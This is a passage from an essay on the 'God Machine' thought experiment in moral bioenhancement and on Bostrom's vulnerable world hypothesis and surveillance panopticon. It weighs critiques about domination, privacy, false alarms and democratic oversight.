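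The comparison with law does suggest a better answer, because Pettit doesn't think laws dominate citizens who properly control the government that makes them. If citizens had the same control over the machine, or if it really could do nothing except prevent murder and similar acts, it would have no power to interfere at will. Sparrow's claim that people would lose their freedom altogether also seems too strong. Many armies could overthrow their governments, and we don't usually call everyone in those countries a slave. But soldiers can refuse orders and the public can see tanks in the streets, while nobody can see the machine at work. Whether it dominates people therefore depends largely on who controls it.

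### Deciding what counts as murder

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris doubts that even a machine with the mental powers of a god could make the distinctions Savulescu and Persson require. An intention to kill doesn't by itself make someone a murderer. A soldier, a woman defending herself and a contract killer may all intend to kill the person in front of them, and the differences between them lie partly outside their brains. Similarly, whether a man is about to commit rape depends on the other person's consent.

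The machine would have an advantage over any court here, because it reads the other person's mind too. It would detect whether the woman's attacker meant to kill her, and would normally have stopped him before she needed to defend herself. It would also detect whether someone was willing to have sex. But reading neurons wouldn't give it a standard for judging these facts. People who agree about every fact can still disagree about how drunk a person can be and give valid consent, or whether a pilot may bomb an arms factory when he knows that the night shift will die.

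One solution is to let the machine work out the moral questions for itself, but Harris thinks this would be dangerous. The machine might decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and so engineer all future children to lack both, without their ever knowing what they had missed. Harris compares this with female genital cutting, which people have often carried out in the name of a god. The example is far-fetched, but the machine is too, and Savulescu and Persson did describe it as teaching and developing itself.

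Savulescu and Persson have changed their account of who sets the limits. In their 2012 version, the machine itself settled the dispute over which acts to prevent. In the version written with Douglas, a "cognitively and morally enhanced government" settles it. Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine, and Savulescu and Persson answered in 2016 that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly.

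### The assembly and the fixed lists

The assembly would deal with borderline acts. Persson and Savulescu think the case for preventing a permitted act would grow stronger if people began to commit it more often. This is hard to reconcile with their reason for a high threshold. If one theft is too minor to justify changing the thief's mind, it doesn't become more serious because other people are stealing too. They would need to argue that many small thefts together do further damage, such as destroying trust.

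The assembly could not change the status of some acts. A black list would permanently forbid acts such as killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, and a white list would permanently permit others. If members were deciding to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy but reply that democracy is fallible, citing Germany's election of Hitler in 1933.

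The example is slightly inaccurate, because President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor when the Nazis held about a third of the seats in parliament. But elected politicians did then vote him dictatorial powers, so the example roughly serves its purpose. It also shows how hard the black list would be to apply. In July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in Hitler's conference room that killed four people, including a stenographer, but Hitler survived. A machine that strictly prevented the killing of innocent people might well have changed Stauffenberg's mind. It would also have stopped Hitler's murders, but only if it had been running all along and nobody had tampered with it.

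Many democracies already put some matters beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. The German constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity. Members of parliament can still argue and vote for such an amendment, and if the constitutional court strikes it down, the public knows.

The machine's lock would work differently. Persson and Savulescu don't say how it would interfere with the assembly, but the machine they describe works by changing people's minds. A member who was starting to find the case for reform persuasive might find it unpersuasive again without knowing why. The public would then learn very little from the debate, because a large majority for keeping the lists might be genuine or the machine's work.

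The lock would also make moral mistakes permanent. English law did not clearly treat a husband who forced sex on his wife as a rapist until 1991. If someone had drawn up the white list in 1950, it might well have included marital rape, and no later assembly could have removed it. The white list would limit the slippery slope that Young describes in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, but only by trusting one generation's judgement over that of every later one. Persson and Savulescu could leave the white list open to revision and fix only a very short black list. Even then, somebody would have to decide what "innocent" means, and the assembly could not safely review the machine while the machine could change the members' minds.

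### Who would build it

Sparrow calls the last difficulty a "bootstrapping" problem. He raises it against moral bioenhancement in general, but it applies even more strongly to the God Machine. Savulescu and Persson think people are morally unfit to handle the technology they already have. The same people, and the institutions they create, would have to build the machine, write its lists and keep it out of the wrong hands. Sparrow notes that Savulescu and Persson acknowledged the problem in an earlier paper, but he thinks they have not dealt with it.

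Savulescu and Persson might reply that a fairly small group would need to succeed only once to build the machine, while living safely with modern weapons requires everyone to behave well indefinitely. But that group would have more power than any government has ever had. Sparrow expects authoritarian regimes to use such technology to make people docile, which he thinks would be easier than making them act for the right reasons. He also fears that rulers would use a bogus science of moral enhancement to claim that they deserved to rule.

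Sparrow argues that it would be unwise to trust any government with this power until there were stronger democratic institutions, national and international regulation, and citizens educated enough to resist demagogues. He suspects that people who had achieved all this could deal with war and climate change without altering anyone's mind.

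## From the machine to preventive surveillance against catastrophe

Nobody knows how to build the God Machine. But governments can already watch people through cameras, and software can interpret much of what the cameras record. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the world might one day need to watch everybody all the time, if somebody discovered an easy way for almost anyone to cause mass destruction.

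### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

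1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

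Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could ask his colleagues to keep quiet, but he would have to reveal the secret to persuade them. The government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists it dismissed would work out why. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would be lying around for years. Eventually people would start blowing up cities, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Several hundred of them acting separately could devastate civilisation, though no one of them could do it alone.

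Surveillance matters most against black balls like easy nukes, which a lone killer could use. Another black ball might be a weapon that made a nuclear first strike safe for the state that launched it, or an experiment that destroyed the world by accident. Or billions of people might profit from small acts that together ruined the climate.

### Changing people's motives

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones would help, but it wouldn't be enough if the danger lasted and no good defence existed.

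Changing motives is closest to what Savulescu and Persson want, but Bostrom expects it to do little against easy nukes. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from this kind of invention by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether the invention would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. A rough calculation shows how he could get his figure. The range from a million people to everyone covers about four powers of ten, and halving a number lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving the residual would prevent devastation in at most about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of the possible cases.

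This weakens the case for moral bioenhancement. A drug that made nearly everyone kinder would do little good if the few people it failed to change could still destroy cities. Bostrom allows an exception for "radically re-engineering human nature on a fully global scale", and the God Machine would be about that radical. It could stop every would-be bomber without making anyone kinder, so it would prevent mass murder better than moral enhancement would.

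Persson and Savulescu's 2008 case for moral enhancement starts, like Bostrom's argument, from the power of a few people to harm millions, but this doesn't show that the God Machine influenced Bostrom. He doesn't mention it, though he thanks Savulescu, among many others, for comments and discussion. In a note, he cites Persson and Savulescu's book *Unfit for the Future* and says that a slightly kinder population might support stronger governance.

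### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might look like. The name comes from the prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard could see into every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

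If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the ways people could use such a system.

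Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the panopticon would cost less than 1% of world GDP. With about 7.7 billion people in 2019, that comes to nearly $1.1 trillion, which was slightly over 1% of world GDP at market exchange rates but under 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

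He also lists dangers. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or help an intolerant majority suppress unpopular beliefs. People who thought everything they said was on the record might become bland and guarded. A world government could fall under the control of a bad ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative.

A dangerous discovery might leave only days to act, too little time for a government to build the panopticon, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designing the system so that several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could use it. Sparrow's worry about unused power applies here too, because people would depend on whoever could switch the system on, even if the tags were never handed out.

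Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that if it is true, we have a reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, and that the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He doesn't say whether this reason outweighs the reasons against doing so.

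Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised Bostrom's paper in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They saw little evidence that draconian policies against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) were necessary or effective, and they feared that an authoritarian state could take over such systems. Bostrom's defenders reply that he was exploring a hypothesis and that he discussed these dangers himself. They are right about what he concluded, but he published the paper in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications at the top, and he writes in it that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides". A minister who read only the list would learn that the world may need ubiquitous surveillance, but very little about why it might be a bad idea.

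### How the panopticon differs from the God Machine

| | God Machine | High-tech panopticon |
|---|---|---|
| What it watches | Thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions | Actions, speech and surroundings |
| When it acts | After an intention forms (2012), or just before or after a decision (2016) | When someone's behaviour looks suspicious |
| How it acts | It changes the person's mind | Officers question, visit or arrest the person |
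| What it prevents | Grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape | Mass destruction above all, but also ordinary crime |
| Who runs it | The machine itself, perhaps with an elected assembly reviewing it | States, with checks on the officers |
| What people know | That it exists and what it is for, but not when it has changed their minds | That they are wearing a tag, and usually when an officer intervenes |

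The God Machine would detect whether a farmer buying fertiliser wanted to grow wheat or make a bomb. The panopticon would record only the purchase and perhaps what he did with the fertiliser. But it would leave his mind alone, and he could explain himself to the officer.

The panopticon also wouldn't do much to restrain the governments that ran it. If a president ordered a nuclear attack, the freedom officers would presumably be working for her. This is partly why Bostrom also wants global governance. He says one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough for his hypothesis. The God Machine would treat the president like everyone else, provided that bombing a city counted as killing innocent people.

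Rakić and Ćirković discussed the God Machine and mass surveillance together in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016), three years before Bostrom's paper. In the 2025 interview, Phaedra Giannopoulou asked Savulescu whether supporters of the machine should also support extreme surveillance, which might produce the same results without intervening in the brain. He said that people should embrace such surveillance if it were perfectly effective and used only to prevent the murder of innocent people and the abuse of children. Savulescu enjoys living in Singapore, which he says has a lot of surveillance and very little crime. There are no cameras in his home, however, whereas Bostrom's panopticon would also monitor people at home.

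### When the system makes mistakes

No real system would be perfectly effective. Suppose that one monitors 8 billion people, of whom 1,000 are planning mass murder. It detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and probably generous to the system. It would produce:

- 990 true alarms (99% of 1,000)
- 10 missed plotters
- about 8 million false alarms (0.1% of the other 7,999,999,000 people)

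A person the system flags has about a one in 8,000 chance of being a plotter. The system misclassifies only a small share of people, but innocent people outnumber plotters by so much that almost every alarm is false.

Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Locking up everyone flagged in the example would mean imprisoning about 8,000 innocent people for each plotter. To reduce that to a hundred, the system could flag at most about one innocent person in 80,000.

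How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after them. In the panopticon, an officer looks at the recording. Reviewing 8 million alarms at ten minutes each would take about 1.3 million hours, a year's work for around 750 people. If the software made that many mistakes every day, reviewing them would take over 250,000 people. Most of those flagged would lose a little privacy and perhaps have to answer a question.

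The God Machine has no officer to check its alarms. Suppose a nurse is about to give a dying man morphine for his pain and the machine mistakes this for murder. It changes her mind, she thinks the decision was her own, and he suffers. Nobody would discover the mistake, so nobody could correct the machine.

Savulescu and Persson compared what a murderer loses with what his victim gains. We would now have to count the innocent people whose minds the machine changed by mistake. If each plotter would have killed a thousand people, there would be about eight mistakes for every life saved, which many people might accept, but if each would have killed one person, there would be about 8,000, and the machine would be much harder to defend.

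Bostrom considers the ten missed plotters the bigger problem. With easy nukes they might destroy ten cities, which would be horrific but probably wouldn't count as devastation by his definition. With a germ that could kill billions, one plotter would be enough, so detecting 99% of them would give hardly any protection. To cut the expected number of missed plotters from ten to 0.1, the system would have to detect 99.99% of plotters, which would probably mean flagging many more innocent people. Bostrom also thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean over 8,000 people rather than 1,000.

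The law already restricts some predictions of this kind. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. It allows AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Police could therefore use software to help investigate a man found with explosives, but not to pick him out solely because of his personality. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security, so a government might argue that it doesn't apply to a panopticon meant to prevent mass destruction. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to prepare for an act of terrorism, so people can be convicted before any attack, but prosecutors have to prove both the intention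 and some conduct, and the accused can defend themselves in court.

### Privacy and an all-knowing God

Even a system that made no mistakes would know a great deal about everyone. Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine might seem to violate a right to privacy, and they reply by comparing it with the Christian God. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An all-knowing God knows everything in everyone's mind.
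2. If people had a right to privacy, God would therefore violate it.
3. A perfectly good being wouldn't violate anyone's rights.
4. So if God is all-knowing and perfectly good, people have no right to privacy.

Savulescu and Persson conclude that perhaps we should reject the right to privacy, in which case the machine doesn't violate it. They also point out that billions of people are comfortable believing in a God who monitors them as the machine would, and that nobody seems to complain about the loss of privacy.

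The argument gives an atheist no reason to abandon the right to privacy, since she doesn't believe in such a God. A believer could reject step 2. We usually want privacy from people who might use what they learn against us, or pass it on to someone who would. A woman may tell her doctor things that she would hate her employer to know. God has no reason to blackmail anyone, and hackers can't steal what he knows, but the owners of a computer might want to use its records, and other people might break into it.

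Persson and Savulescu consider a similar reply, that the machine might malfunction while God is incorruptible. They answer that a God who allows the torture of children may not be perfectly good, so we can't be sure what he will allow in future. He might not even stop a psychopath from destroying humanity. "Perhaps GM [the God Machine] would be after all more reliable", they write. But doubts about God show at most that some believers trust him too easily, and they don't make a computer any safer.

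Rakić and Ćirković, a bioethicist and an astronomer, object to the comparison for another reason. They say that God leaves people free to sin in the Jewish, Christian and Islamic traditions, so they would rather call the device a "police machine". Persson and Savulescu accept this difference but think it counts in the machine's favour, because they don't believe a right to autonomy includes a right to commit atrocities.

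### Survival and freedom

Rakić and Ćirković agree with Bostrom that preventing some catastrophes seems to require strong surveillance and global coordination. Terrorists could hide or move an illegal biology laboratory much more easily than most nuclear installations. But Rakić and Ćirković warn against wanting to survive at any cost. They think freedom is part of what makes us human, so taking it away does people some "existential harm" even if everyone lives. In their view, compulsory moral bioenhancement would do this harm. They note that Persson and Savulescu favoured compulsion in 2008 and later neither advocated nor opposed it.

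Calling every loss of freedom existential is a stretch, because people who lose some of their freedom may win it back, while an extinct species can't recover. The argument is stronger against a tyranny that could never end. Rakić and Ćirković think a future totalitarian state might be far more stable than past ones, because it would have better surveillance and, with longer-lived rulers, fewer succession crises.

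They exaggerate what the God Machine does, saying that it removes a wish to act immorally as soon as someone has it, but their political objection doesn't depend on this mistake. An elected government that ran the machine would still be deciding what its citizens were allowed to will.

Their alternative is voluntary moral bioenhancement, which would encourage people to think about the long term and respect one another's liberty. This avoids compulsion but, like a voluntary God Machine, it would miss the most dangerous people. It might do more for problems like climate change, though Bostrom doubts even that. He suspects that at least half the world's population might do something collectively ruinous to save less than 1% of their income. If they became altruistic enough to refuse any saving below 2%, that would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.
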